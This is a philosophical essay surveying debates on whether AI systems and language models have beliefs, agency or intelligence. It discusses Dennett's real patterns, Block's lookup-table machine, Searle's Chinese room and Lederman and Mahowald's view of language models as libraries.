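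The same thing can happen with machines. In earlier work, Dennett described two people who agree about everything a device will do but disagree about which program it is running, and so about which of its outputs are errors. He thought the question of which program it is *really* running has no answer. Similarly, one user of a chatbot might explain a flattering answer by saying that it wants to please, and another by saying that it wants to be accurate but misjudged the work. Further conversations will often show that one of them is wrong. If they never do, Dennett's realism does not guarantee that there is a fact about what the chatbot wants, even though some might expect realism to.

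### Whether observers create the patterns

Dennett links patterns to recognition, which seems to make them depend on whoever is looking. He accepted that what people notice depends heavily on their senses, interests and training. Most of us would see no pattern in a frame of dots rewritten as a string of letters and digits. Expert chess players can reproduce a position from a real game after a glance but do much worse when the same pieces stand on random squares, whereas beginners find both boards equally hard.

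Even so, the pattern itself does not depend on the observer. The rewritten frame still has a shorter description even if nobody suspects it. Gładziejewski argues that it isn't up to us whether a short program reproduces certain data, but several programs may do so, and which one we should use depends on how much detail we need, how serious mistakes would be and how much calculation we can do. Beings with no interest in chess might study the Life machine for years without noticing that it was playing chess. They would have overlooked something, which would be impossible if the pattern existed only because chess players took an interest in it.

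### Whether patterns cause anything

Beliefs are supposed to affect what people do. Several readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* thought Dennett had abandoned this idea, because a pattern in a person's behaviour doesn't seem able to produce that behaviour.

Dennett replied with the example of a restaurant that puts a sign reading "Free Lunch" in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing its colour or lettering will affect the crowd much less than changing what passers-by can understand by it. To predict the size of the crowd, we have to know what people will come to believe. Dennett took this to be ordinary causation, which researchers can test by varying one thing and seeing whether another changes. He thought philosophers miss it because they take their examples of causes from physics and chemistry.

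*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defines a "difference-making cause" in a way that fits this reply. A mental state is the difference-making cause of an action if the person would not have acted without it, and would still have acted in other, similar circumstances if she had it. List's example is raising his arm to vote in a committee. If he had not intended to vote yes, his arm would have stayed down. If he had intended to, but his neurons had been in a slightly different state, it would still have gone up. A full description of his brain at that moment includes many details that made no difference, so it is better to cite his intention as the cause.

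This is a good answer to the charge that patterns cause nothing, and it gives researchers something to look for inside a machine. In one of Cummins's chess programs, the queen comes out early only because good opponents lure it out. Someone who said that the program *thinks* the queen should come out early would struggle to find a state she could alter to change that supposed belief. In a second program, which adopts the goal of moving its highest-rated piece, she could alter the goal. Both programs show the pattern in their moves, but only the second program's goal looks like a difference-making cause.

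### Whether too many things count

McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, argues that Dennett has no good way to avoid counting every pattern as real. We can subtract any pattern from a set of measurements of the same length and call the remainder noise, so that the measurements are the sum of the pattern and the noise. We can do the same with infinitely many other patterns. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. A similar conclusion about minds would be disastrous, because we could ascribe any beliefs to anything if we treated enough of its behaviour as noise.

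The compression test seems to prevent this. One can describe the frame with the neat bars as a portrait of Abraham Lincoln with many exceptions, but the portrait and its exceptions would take more than 900 bits. Few frames can be shortened much, either. There are $2^{900}$ possible frames and fewer than $2^{881}$ messages of 880 bits or less, so in any given code, under one frame in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

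McAllister thinks that compression is a poor guide to what the world contains. He imagines a structure that leaves a trace in some measurements. An experimenter could carefully change the other causes so that a bogus pattern compresses the new measurements better, even though the original structure still exists and leaves its trace in them.

Dennett has little reason to reject this example. His own program printed bars in the last frame and then obscured them, and he denied that the frame contains them. He was interested in which patterns are in the data, while McAllister wants to know what in the world produced the data. The objection is therefore serious for anyone who thinks beliefs are hidden structures and predictive success is our evidence for them, but much less so for someone who thinks that having beliefs consists in behaving in the patterned way.

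Dennett also expected a real pattern to support successful bets on new data. McAllister objects that when a pattern fits new data badly, we learn only that the pattern comes with more noise in those data, and that any cut-off for acceptable noise would be arbitrary. But chance is a cut-off that nobody has to choose, because Jones stops making money if his bets do no better than chance.

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter rule, roughly that a pattern is real only if no other pattern makes the same predictions more economically. McAllister takes this to allow at most one real pattern in any set of data, and he gives a good example of why that is too few. The sea is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the earth rotates. It is also some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because the earth's mass is unevenly distributed,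 and tides, currents and winds add smaller variations. One set of measurements contains all of these patterns, and oceanographers can explain each of them.

In *Really Real Patterns* (2021), Tyler Millhouse suggested another restriction, based on how much work it takes to read the pattern into the system. He treats an interpretation as a program that translates the system's physical states into states of the pattern. If a short program is enough, there is good reason to say the system contains the pattern. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of his view says that the more complex the interpretation has to be, the less real the pattern is likely to be. As a warning, it mentions a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show activity because of how researchers had analysed the measurements.

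Suppose someone claims that the ripples in a bucket of water are playing chess. She could make the ripples fit any game she liked by drawing up a table afterwards that pairs each state of the water with a position on the board. If players have about thirty legal moves at each turn, the record of a game of eighty turns contains about 390 bits. Her table would have to supply nearly all of them, and she would need another table for the next game. With a real chess computer, one short program that reads the right part of its memory will give the position in every game.

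Millhouse's restriction deals well with the bucket because it takes into account the physical system as well as its apparent moves. The restriction depends on the language used to write the interpreting program, but changing the language alters the length of the shortest program by no more than a fixed amount. The choice should therefore matter little when the difference in complexity is as great as that between the bucket and the computer. A system that has a few systematic habits and needs a moderately long interpretation would be a harder case. Millhouse's criterion would make the reality of its beliefs a matter of degree, which is reasonable but may frustrate someone who wants a yes or no.

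### Fluids, atoms and beliefs

The philosopher of physics David Wallace (2024) argues in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* that almost everything physicists study is a pattern, as beliefs are. His argument is relevant to people who accept that predictive patterns are real but may still feel that they are lesser things than solid objects.

He asks what is in a sealed box of water. According to one theory, it contains about $10^{24}$ atoms or molecules moving in empty space. According to another, it contains a continuous fluid whose density and temperature vary smoothly from place to place. It would be absurd to say the box contains no water just because the atomic theory does not include a fluid.

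Wallace thinks that the view that the fluid is simply all the atoms taken together fits the physics badly. A collection of separate points is not a smooth continuum, and in the clearest derivations he knows, physicists identify the fluid with certain large-scale variations in how the particles are distributed.

An instrumentalist might say that "fluid" is just a convenient word for atoms arranged in a certain way. By the same reasoning, atoms are a convenient fiction too, because they depend on subatomic physics, which only approximates something deeper that physicists have not yet discovered. The instrumentalist would also have to say this of the scientists who find these fictions convenient.

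Wallace prefers what he calls Dennett's Criterion, under which a large-scale object is a pattern in smaller-scale things and is real if theories that include it are useful, above all in explaining and predicting. Fluids meet this criterion, and so do people's beliefs, because the intentional stance gives a fairly reliable account of what people do. Beliefs exist at the scales and in the circumstances where that account works. Fluids and electrons exist in the same way, and Wallace thinks there are real patterns at every scale.

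Wallace admits a weakness in the principle. A scientist who uses the theory of fluids and calls fluids real will do the same research as one who uses the theory without calling them real. If "real" means only that it is useful to talk this way, Wallace has returned to instrumentalism.

He solves this by starting from the mathematics. It is mathematically true that the equations for atoms lead approximately to the equations for fluids. Convenience matters only when we describe the result in ordinary language as a world of objects with properties, and it matters just as much when we describe atoms. On this view, the role of convenience is no more a reason to doubt that beliefs are real than to doubt that anything else is.

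This challenges anyone who calls a machine's goals "just patterns" but wouldn't say the same about water. Wallace recognises that the comparison is weaker in one way, because physicists have derived the behaviour of many fluids from that of their atoms, while no one has derived psychology from the workings of the brain. He offers his remarks about minds tentatively, and says that it had better be possible to understand the mechanisms that make the intentional stance work. By that standard, someone who credits a language model with goals because its answers are predictable is relying on an explanation that researchers have yet to complete, though that explanation need not identify a separate part of the network for each goal.

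### From useful to real in a machine

List applies this view to AI. In his account, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls its actions through its own intentional states. His case for the first condition bears on intelligence whatever one thinks about free will.

Dennett counts something as an intentional system whenever the intentional stance works on it. List thinks this definition makes agency depend too much on the observer, and he treats the stance's success as evidence of agency instead. A driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. Similarly, we believe in gravity because it explains so much, but we don't think gravity consists in our finding that explanation helpful. If treating an AI system as an agent explains what it does, and especially if nothing else explains it well, List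 thinks we have good evidence that it is an agent.

List argues that a true description at one level does not make a description at another level false. Electricity flows through a computer's chips, and the computer is also running a word processor. People consist of cells that follow the laws of chemistry, and they also vote and keep promises. List makes this point in reply to the objection that it is useful to talk *as if* a system were an agent but that in reality it only follows an algorithm.

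The reply shows that an algorithm can be an agent, but not that any particular algorithm is one. To show that, List needs the claim about explanation. If usefulness were enough, a thermostat would count as an agent, because we can say that it wants the room at twenty degrees and believes the room is colder. But we can explain the thermostat just as easily by its mechanism. List would therefore ascribe free will to a system only if treating it as an agent that makes choices is clearly better than the alternatives.

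List puts the chess computer in the same class as the thermostat. He says one could describe it, without mentioning goals, as a device that passes from each position on the board to a particular next position. The compression test suggests that he is too quick. There are more than $10^{40}$ possible chess positions, so nobody could write out that rule position by position. A short statement of the rule is that the computer picks the move that scores best by a certain measure, and List concedes in a note that someone who has to put it like that may still be using the language of choice. Talk of beliefs does not shorten the description of a thermostat, but it greatly shortens the description of a chess computer, as Dennett's opponent found.

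List says that the case for AI agency is good if a system is so complex that explaining it without talk of agency is practically infeasible. This seems to make agency depend on how clever the explainers are. Wallace recalls Dennett's answer to a similar worry. Alien scientists who could predict a human being atom by atom would not need the intentional stance, but they would be missing something about us if they had never noticed that it gives much simpler predictions.

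Being unable to predict a system from its smallest parts is not enough to show that it is an agent. Nobody can forecast a storm by following every molecule of air, so meteorologists use pressure and temperature, without inferring that the storm has plans. To argue that agency is indispensable for explaining a language model, one has to compare it with other high-level descriptions that might work, and not just with a list of the billions of numbers in the network.

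Since List regards predictive success as evidence, he can allow other evidence to outweigh it. If researchers opened up a predictable machine and found nothing in it that worked at all like a belief or a goal, he could conclude that it was not an agent. By Dennett's definition, the machine would still be an intentional system as long as the predictions kept succeeding.

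## The view that inner workings decide

Jerry Fodor would have denied that a predictable machine has beliefs if nothing inside it worked like a belief. Ned Block described a machine of this kind in detail and concluded that it would have no intelligence, even though its conversation would be faultless.

### Sentences in the head

Fodor held that to believe something is to have a representation of it in one's head. He thought these representations were sentences in an inner code, the language of thought, which need not resemble English. On his view, a woman who believes that the shop is shut has a sentence in her brain with that meaning, and her brain uses it as a basis for action. If she merely hoped that the shop was shut, her brain would contain the same sentence but use it differently.

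These structures can cause things because they have a physical form, as printed words do. A computer can derive $q$ from "$p$" and "if $p$ then $q$" by reacting only to the shapes of the symbols, and the result will still be true if the premises are. Fodor thought that the brain works in much the same way, so one thought can bring about another that follows from it. In his view, we can predict what the woman will do from what she believes and wants because our reasoning parallels steps that really take place in her head.

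He also had an argument that doesn't depend on prediction. Anyone who can think that the dog chased the cat can also think that the cat chased the dog. This would be puzzling if the two thoughts had nothing in common, but we should expect it if the brain builds both from the same parts.

Cummins's chess programs show that successful prediction doesn't establish that there are sentences in the head. Proving that inner workings matter requires a case in which two systems behave alike but only one is intelligent.

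### The definition that Block set out to refute

Block wanted to refute the claim that being intelligent consists in behaving intelligently. He first improved the claim so that nobody could accuse him of attacking a weak version.

If we define intelligence as passing Turing's test, we can't say that an unintelligent machine passed by luck, or that an intelligent one failed because of a blown fuse. We could avoid this by defining it as a disposition to pass, but the definition would still depend on the judge. A judge may fail intelligent machines that don't think like people, as Turing foresaw, and may also be too easily fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, from 1966, imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's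 secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thought it silly to make the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible people are.

He therefore dropped the judge. He granted that someone could say what makes a reply "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence. He also replaced "disposition" with "capacity", because a paralysed person, or one who thinks it wise to play the fool, isn't disposed to answer sensibly but still has the capacity to. Under the resulting definition, conversational intelligence is the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks.

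The usual objections to behaviourism don't work against this definition. An actor who feels no pain can behave as though he were in agony, so pain can't just be a matter of behaviour. But it is hard to imagine someone with no intelligence pretending perfectly to be intelligent, whatever the subject. Block set out to describe such a person, though.

### A machine that looks everything up

Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. In principle, a very large team of programmers could go through them all and keep those in which one party's remarks are always sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers would imagine what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

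The machine stores these conversations. When the judge types a sentence, it finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge answers, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines so far and prints the fourth line of one of them. A version that needs less storage keeps one reply to each opening remark, then one reply to each thing the judge might say after that, and so on.

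The machine meets the definition because it answers sensibly and would have done so whatever the judge had said. Yet Block thinks that anyone who knows how it works can see that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He concludes that the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. He also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

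Block argues that this reasoning does not deny intelligence to every program that people write. He says programmers could build a machine that learns and solves problems for itself. The machine's intelligence would then be its own, much as a child's intelligence is her own however much her parents did to produce it.

Block gives two different explanations of what is wrong with the table machine. The first is that its replies only echo other people. He imagines a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know his method, the games are no evidence that Jones is clever. But in a footnote, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come together by a cosmic accident, in which case it would echo nobody. On this second explanation, the machine is unintelligent because it only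 matches strings and prints the next one. So on Block's considered view, we would need to know how a language model produces its replies to judge whether it is intelligent. The common complaint that these systems only repeat what people have written would not settle the question.

### A body controlled from Mars

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a similar case in *Sense and Content* (1983). A body looks and moves like a human's, but it has a radio link in place of a brain. The link connects it to a computer on Mars, which stores what a typical person would do next after every possible history of stimulation. The computer looks up the matching entry and sends back instructions. The body does what a person would do in any situation, but Peacocke denied that it has beliefs or desires.

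This case bears more directly on Dennett's view than one about a machine that only types. Someone who took the intentional stance towards the body could predict when it would duck, wave to a bus driver or go to the fridge as well as they could for a human neighbour.

Remote control does not by itself rule out intelligence. If surgeons kept a woman's brain in another building and connected it to her body by radio, she would still be thinking. Block makes a related point about a two-way radio, which gives sensible answers because somebody at the other end hears the questions and thinks about them. Nobody hears the questions people ask his machine, because the programmers finished their work before the conversation began. Peacocke's case likewise depends on there being only a table at the other end.

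### Why this is not prejudice against Martians

Block took seriously the worry that a view that looks inside a system might favour systems built like us. He imagines that we meet Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, and that psychologists then discover their minds work very differently from ours. For example, we might reason directly with sentences of our own language, while they first translate everything into a logical notation. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent.

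Psychologism doesn't require that conclusion, because it only excludes certain ways of producing behaviour. Someone can deny that a system which looks up every reply is intelligent without thinking that all intelligent things work in the same way.

Fodor's view is more demanding. If beliefs have to be sentences in an inner code, a Martian whose brain contained no such sentences would have no beliefs, even if it wrote good papers for our journals. The same would be true of a neural network. Block's argument doesn't support that stronger claim. He says only that intelligence needs some "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, and admits he can't say much more about what this richness is.

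### Two attempts to save behaviour

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He argues that the example supports a form of behaviourism, and agrees with Wittgenstein that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

It is difficult to find a flaw in the machine's behaviour. A critic could object that a table recorded last year can't discuss this morning's news. Block answers that Robinson Crusoe couldn't either, and the programmers could choose to imitate someone like him. A critic could also object that words in a typed conversation aren't connected to anything the machine sees or does. That is a real difference from a person, but Block argues that the senses need to deliver only finitely many distinguishable signals in a given time, so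 a robot could look up its movements too. Peacocke's body, for example, would pass the salt when asked. A critic could still insist that genuine speakers must have learned their words in the right way, but this would bring in the causes of behaviour, which behaviourists wanted to leave out.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the table machine lacks intelligence. He imagines that scientists have written a program that thinks as Aunt Bertha does, leaving consciousness aside. Programmers routinely use software called a compiler to rewrite a program so that it runs faster and gives the same results. For example, a compiler may replace a loop that repeats an instruction three times with three copies of the instruction. McDermott argues that if the Aunt Bertha program only had to run for an hour, enough such rewriting would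 turn it into the table machine. He sees no plausible point during the rewriting at which the program would stop being intelligent.

This shows less than it seems to. A man can go bald even though the loss of no particular hair makes him bald. The compiler would also have to work out what the Aunt Bertha program would say in every possible conversation, and it is hard to see how it could do so without in effect running the program through all of them. In that case the thinking would happen during the rewriting, and the table would just record the results. McDermott disqualifies a table that actors have filled in by playing out every conversation, because he thinks the judge would really be talking to the actors after a delay, and the same objection seems to apply to his compiler.

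He is more persuasive when he warns against picturing the machine as a clerk with a big book. Every computer looks up its next instruction somewhere, and nobody thinks this alone shows that computers can't think. We should judge the table and the program that searches it as one system. But that system still does nothing with a question except find the matching entry.

### How big the table would be

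Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, estimates the table's size. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words, there are $10{,}000^{100} = 10^{400}$ possible strings of 100 words, each perhaps a minute of talk. There are about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe, so each atom would have to hold $10^{320}$ entries.

Most of those strings are nonsense, but a judge is free to type nonsense and the machine must have an answer. Block counted only meaningful sentences in his own estimate. He assumed that there are $10^{15}$ of them with twenty words and that an hour's test contains a hundred sentences, which makes $10^{1500}$ conversations. The tree version is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark, but each remark by the judge still multiplies the number of branches by $10^{15}$. After five remarks the tree has $10^{75}$ branches, and after six $10^{90}$,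 which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters per turn, mostly in common words, and estimates that there are $10^{367}$ possible inputs each time. Fifty exchanges would then produce about $10^{18,350}$ branches. He gives the total as $10^{17,500}$, but the error hardly matters here.

Programmers could shrink the table with a few tricks. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to recall the name. The full table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Fred, Michio and every other name. A program could instead store whatever name the judge gives and use one branch for every name. This saves an enormous amount of space, but the program now does something much more like remembering a name. McDermott says that nobody has shown how a few tricks of this kind could make the table small enough while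 leaving the machine as trivial as before. Anyone who tried to do it thoroughly would have to solve the ordinary problems of artificial intelligence.

### Whether an impossible machine can refute anything

Block knew that nobody could build his machine, but he argued that it only has to be conceivable, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. If a definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a better one. We could also reject it if the only things it wrongly classified as alive were imaginary.

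He also considered the view that the definition is a law of psychology, not an account of what the word means. If some region of the universe had matter that could be divided without limit, the whole table might fit inside a human head. The laws of physics there might differ from ours, but people living there could have the same psychology as we do. The machine would still answer sensibly without thinking, so the supposed law would be false even though human psychology was unchanged.

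Another objection is that the machine works only if the test has a time limit. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. A behaviourist could respond that people would go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died. But the behaviourist would then be talking about memory, motivation and the mechanisms of language, after setting out to define intelligence without mentioning them.

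These replies are good arguments against a definition of intelligence, but they don't show that a real judge should worry that a machine is using a lookup table. Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist, has defended Turing's test by adding a limit on the size of the machine. If we know that a machine is far too small to hold the table, a long, sensible conversation is evidence that it is computing its answers.

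Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, describes this kind of reply and its appeal. Computer scientists distinguish problems that need moderately more computing resources as they get longer from problems whose resource needs multiply with every step. The table belongs to the second group. To explain how a compact program could hold the same conversation, we would have to suppose it had representations of abstract concepts, abilities to learn and reason, and much else that we expect to find in a mind. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but declines to endorse it, since it seems to imply that a program could be sentient or intelligent *because* it was compact.

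One can accept the reply's point that a limit on size can be evidence that a machine works out its answers, without accepting that being small is part of being intelligent. In the same way, a small suitcase is good evidence that a traveller hasn't packed her whole wardrobe, but its size doesn't make her choice of clothes sensible.

Block considers a version that does put the limit into the definition, which he credits to Dennett, who told him he accepted it. In this version, intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an explosive growth in searching. Block points out that this makes intelligence depend on what happens inside, as he wanted. He also finds the condition unclear. If the method only has to put off the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings may not qualify, because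 our own methods might also break down on longer tasks.

Block then describes machines that might meet the condition and still, he thinks, lack intelligence. One calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and makes a robot move as the person would have moved. Another does the same with a theory of the person's neurons, and a third with a theory of her psychology. None of them needs a table of conversations, and an extra hour of conversation just means solving the same equations for longer. Block says that when the robot discusses philosophy, the machine is working out what someone doing philosophy would do, not doing philosophy itself. He admits he has no room to argue for this properly. His verdict on these machines is much less obvious than his verdict on the table, because they do a lot of internal processing.

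### Measuring the difference between a table and a method

Choi, in a preprint from April 2026, tries to turn the difference between looking things up and working them out into a number. He defines the "intelligence density" of a system $S$ as

$$I(S) = \frac{\log_2 N(S)}{C(S)}$$

where $C(S)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the system, including its program and stored data, and $N(S)$ is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one is of almost no help in describing the other. The measure is high when a short description yields many different answers.

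Multiplication is his main example. A table of single-digit products has 100 entries of about 7 bits each. A schoolchild's method adds about 100 bits of rules for carrying to this table, for a total of about 800 bits, and works for numbers of any length. There are $10^{2n}$ pairs of $n$-digit numbers, so $\log_2 N$ is about $6.6n$. The sizes below are Choi's, and the densities follow from them.

| System | Questions covered | $\log_2 N$ | Size in bits | Density |
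|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of single-digit products | 100 | 6.6 | 700 | 0.0095 |
| Table of 100 × 100 products | 10,000 | 13.3 | 70,000 | 0.00019 |
| Method, used on two-digit numbers | 10,000 | 13.3 | 800 | 0.017 |
| Method, used on 100-digit numbers | $10^{200}$ | 664 | 800 | 0.83 |
| Table of 100-word conversations | $10^{400}$ | 1,329 | about $10^{403}$ | about $10^{-400}$ |

Choi prints a density of 0.00005 for the larger multiplication table, but his own figures give 0.00019. The method answers the same 10,000 questions with a density nearly ninety times as high. As the numbers being multiplied get longer, the method's density grows without limit, while a table's falls towards zero. Choi says that a system *knows* a subject if it can give an unlimited number of independent outputs while its own size stays fixed.

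This leads Choi to the odd conclusion that the circuits that add numbers inside a computer compute sums without knowing addition. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers can handle $2^{128}$ pairs, about $3 \times 10^{38}$, without storing any of the answers. Adding numbers twice as long takes about twice as many gates. Both $\log_2 N$ and $C$ grow in proportion to the length of the numbers, so the density stays roughly constant.

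He is more generous to a man with a pencil. The man knows only how to add single digits and carry, but he applies that rule repeatedly, and the paper he writes on doesn't count towards his size. By that standard, a tiny circuit that adds one digit at a time would know addition if someone connected it to a long enough tape and a mechanism for moving along it. The much larger 64-bit circuit would not know addition without the same equipment. The distinction between a method that works at any length and one that works only up to a fixed length is useful, but it is far less clear that it separates knowing from not knowing, especially when it depends on what we count as part of the system.

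The number of bits in a system, and so its density, depends on how we describe the system. If engineers store the same network's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, its density doubles, although Choi points out that this doesn't change whether the density grows. His definition also doesn't require correct outputs. He calls a system that produces endless wrong answers a powerful generaliser with poor calibration, and he concedes that a truly random source technically meets his criterion. To exclude it, he has to add a separate requirement of correctness, and for most conversations nobody has an exact rule for what counts as correct.

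He lists language models and human brains among the systems that know, because their size is fixed while the number of their possible outputs grows. But he classifies these systems without measuring them. A model of fixed size can produce increasingly long text, but that doesn't show that it can correctly multiply increasingly long numbers. And although a short multiplication program clearly meets the criterion, few people would say that it thinks or reasons in Block's sense.

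### What the table machine implies for real ones

Block's argument succeeds against anyone who says that intelligence is simply the capacity to behave intelligently. Some philosophers doubt that Turing said this. McDermott quotes Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his game thinks. A machine that could exist only under different laws of physics is not a counterexample to that claim.

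A language model cannot be a table of this kind either. According to Choi, such a model has around $10^{12}$ adjustable numbers. At 16 bits each, they could hold about 12 billion replies of 100 words if they stored nothing else, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion possible remarks of just three words. A model may well have memorised answers to common questions, but if it keeps replying sensibly to long questions that nobody has asked before, it must be assembling many of its answers from parts it reuses.

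The model might still work in many ways, from applying general principles to combining thousands of narrow tricks that handle the questions people usually ask. Block suggested that a machine with a modest table and a set of tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop listening. His argument gives a reason to look inside a machine before calling it intelligent, but apart from ruling out a table, it offers little guidance on what we would have to find there.

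## Whether a model of intelligent people is itself intelligent

Block thought that a machine that simulated a philosopher's neurons would only be working out what she would say, not doing philosophy. People often make the same complaint about language models, because developers first train them to predict what people would write. The complaint applies even to a model that works out every answer afresh instead of using a lookup table, because it might still only be imitating a thinker.

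### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for this complaint in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His main example was the work of Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, who wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, the right answer is no, although that isn't stated in the story. Schank's programs could answer such questions, and Searle wanted to refute the claim that the programs literally understood the stories.

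Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which characters to pass out of the room when people pass other characters in, and he recognises the characters only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call some of the writing a story and some of it questions, and they call what he passes back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers will be as good as a native speaker's, but he still won't understand a word of them. Yet he does everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

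Searle's claim is much broader than Block's. Block objected to one way of producing sensible replies and thought a machine with richer processing might be intelligent. Searle's argument covers every program, including language models, because a person could follow the program's rules without understanding anything. With enough time and paper, Searle could do all of a network's multiplications and additions by hand and produce fluent Chinese without learning what it meant.

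A common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rules and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

A defender of the system can say that the man's head now contains two sets of beliefs, one behind his English answers and one behind his Chinese answers. Searle objected that the Chinese part knows only which squiggles follow which, while the English part knows that the story is about a hamburger. But this describes what the man knows about the Chinese symbols, which nobody disputed. Searle was right, however, that good answers can't settle whether the system understands, since the argument is about whether they are enough. His example shows that someone can carry out a program without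 understanding what it is about, but it leaves open whether anything else understands.

Searle accepted that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines. He allowed that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, just as photosynthesis might be possible without chlorophyll. In his view, a thinking machine needs causal powers equal to the brain's, and which materials have them is an empirical question. He argued that a program can't supply those powers, because the same program could run on almost anything, even a system of water pipes.

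### Storms and sums

Searle also thought that expecting a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything was as odd as expecting a simulation of a storm to make people wet.

Some simulations do produce what they simulate, though. A program that simulates a pocket calculator and gives 391 for 17 × 23 has multiplied the two numbers, because multiplying only requires getting from two numbers to their product by a suitable method, and any material that can carry out the method will do. A simulated storm isn't wet, because wetness depends on what a storm is made of and there is no rain in the computer. Whether a model of intelligent people is itself intelligent therefore depends largely on whether intelligence requires a particular material, as a storm does, or only a suitable method, as multiplication does.

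Some of what we call intelligence is clearly like arithmetic, in that imitating it correctly means doing it. Suppose a language model writes a proof by predicting what a mathematician would write next. If every step follows, the proof is as valid as a mathematician's. The same is true of finding a checkmate or repairing a faulty program. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems like these, a good enough model of intelligent people has it.

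Searle would not have accepted the comparison. He said that an adding machine understands nothing, and that any meaning a computer's symbols seem to have comes from its programmers and users. On this view, the marks on the calculator's screen stand for 391 only because people read them that way, whereas a chess player's thought that her queen is in danger is intrinsically about the queen.

Searle's point doesn't affect the proof, which is valid even if its symbols have only the meaning that people give them. It matters more for beliefs and desires, since it is hard to see how the model itself could believe a theorem if its words are about numbers only because people read them that way. People can therefore ignore Searle's distinction if they take intelligence to be an ability to solve problems, but not if they follow Block and take it to consist in beliefs and desires.

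The comparison with storms also hides a difference between simulating something and predicting it. A meteorologist may simulate a storm by calculating how air pressure and temperature change from hour to hour, while a sailor may predict one from a falling barometer without simulating anything. Developers train language models on text that people produced by thinking, and a model might likewise predict the text without reproducing the thinking. Even if simulated thinking is real thinking, someone still has to show that the model simulates it.

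### Words on loan from a library

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have already written. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this comparison into a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, language models transmit existing knowledge and have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and any meaning their words have must come from the people who wrote the training text.

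If a page about Shakespeare blows into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copies still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make them, because a causal chain connects it to the name the author wrote. Language models, however, write sentences that nobody has written before. If a program that picked words at random happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald think the sentence would mean nothing, like letters the wind had formed in sand.

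They argue that a language model differs from the random program because it also inherits the way people put words together. They imagine a program that swaps the names in a human sentence. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. Similarly, a language model writes intelligible text because it learned from intelligible text written by people, and it would write gibberish if developers had trained it on gibberish. The comparison with a library can therefore account for new sentences.

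New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who published a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But if nobody had called him that before, the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

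Perhaps other people lend the name its meaning. Lederman and Mahowald consider several candidates:

- The people who rate a model's answers during its later training might do it. But a model without that training could probably coin names just as well.
- The developers might do it, as the maker of a precise thermometer intends its readings to stand for temperatures, including ones nobody has thought of. But suppose one team builds a network as a chatbot and another builds the same network to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the chatbot's invented names referred to anyone.
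- The user who asked for the name might do it. But if a program produced prompts at random and happened to produce this one, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
- The reader might do it. Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising answer, but it risks counting too much as language. Suppose frogs evolved to make a sound like "rain" before wet nights. English speakers could learn about the weather from them, but the frogs wouldn't be using the English word.

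These objections depend on judgements about strange cases that a supporter of the library view may not share. She could say that "Marion Starlight" refers to nobody, and that the model's other words still get their meaning from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with this answer, though it means denying that apparently meaningful text is meaningful.

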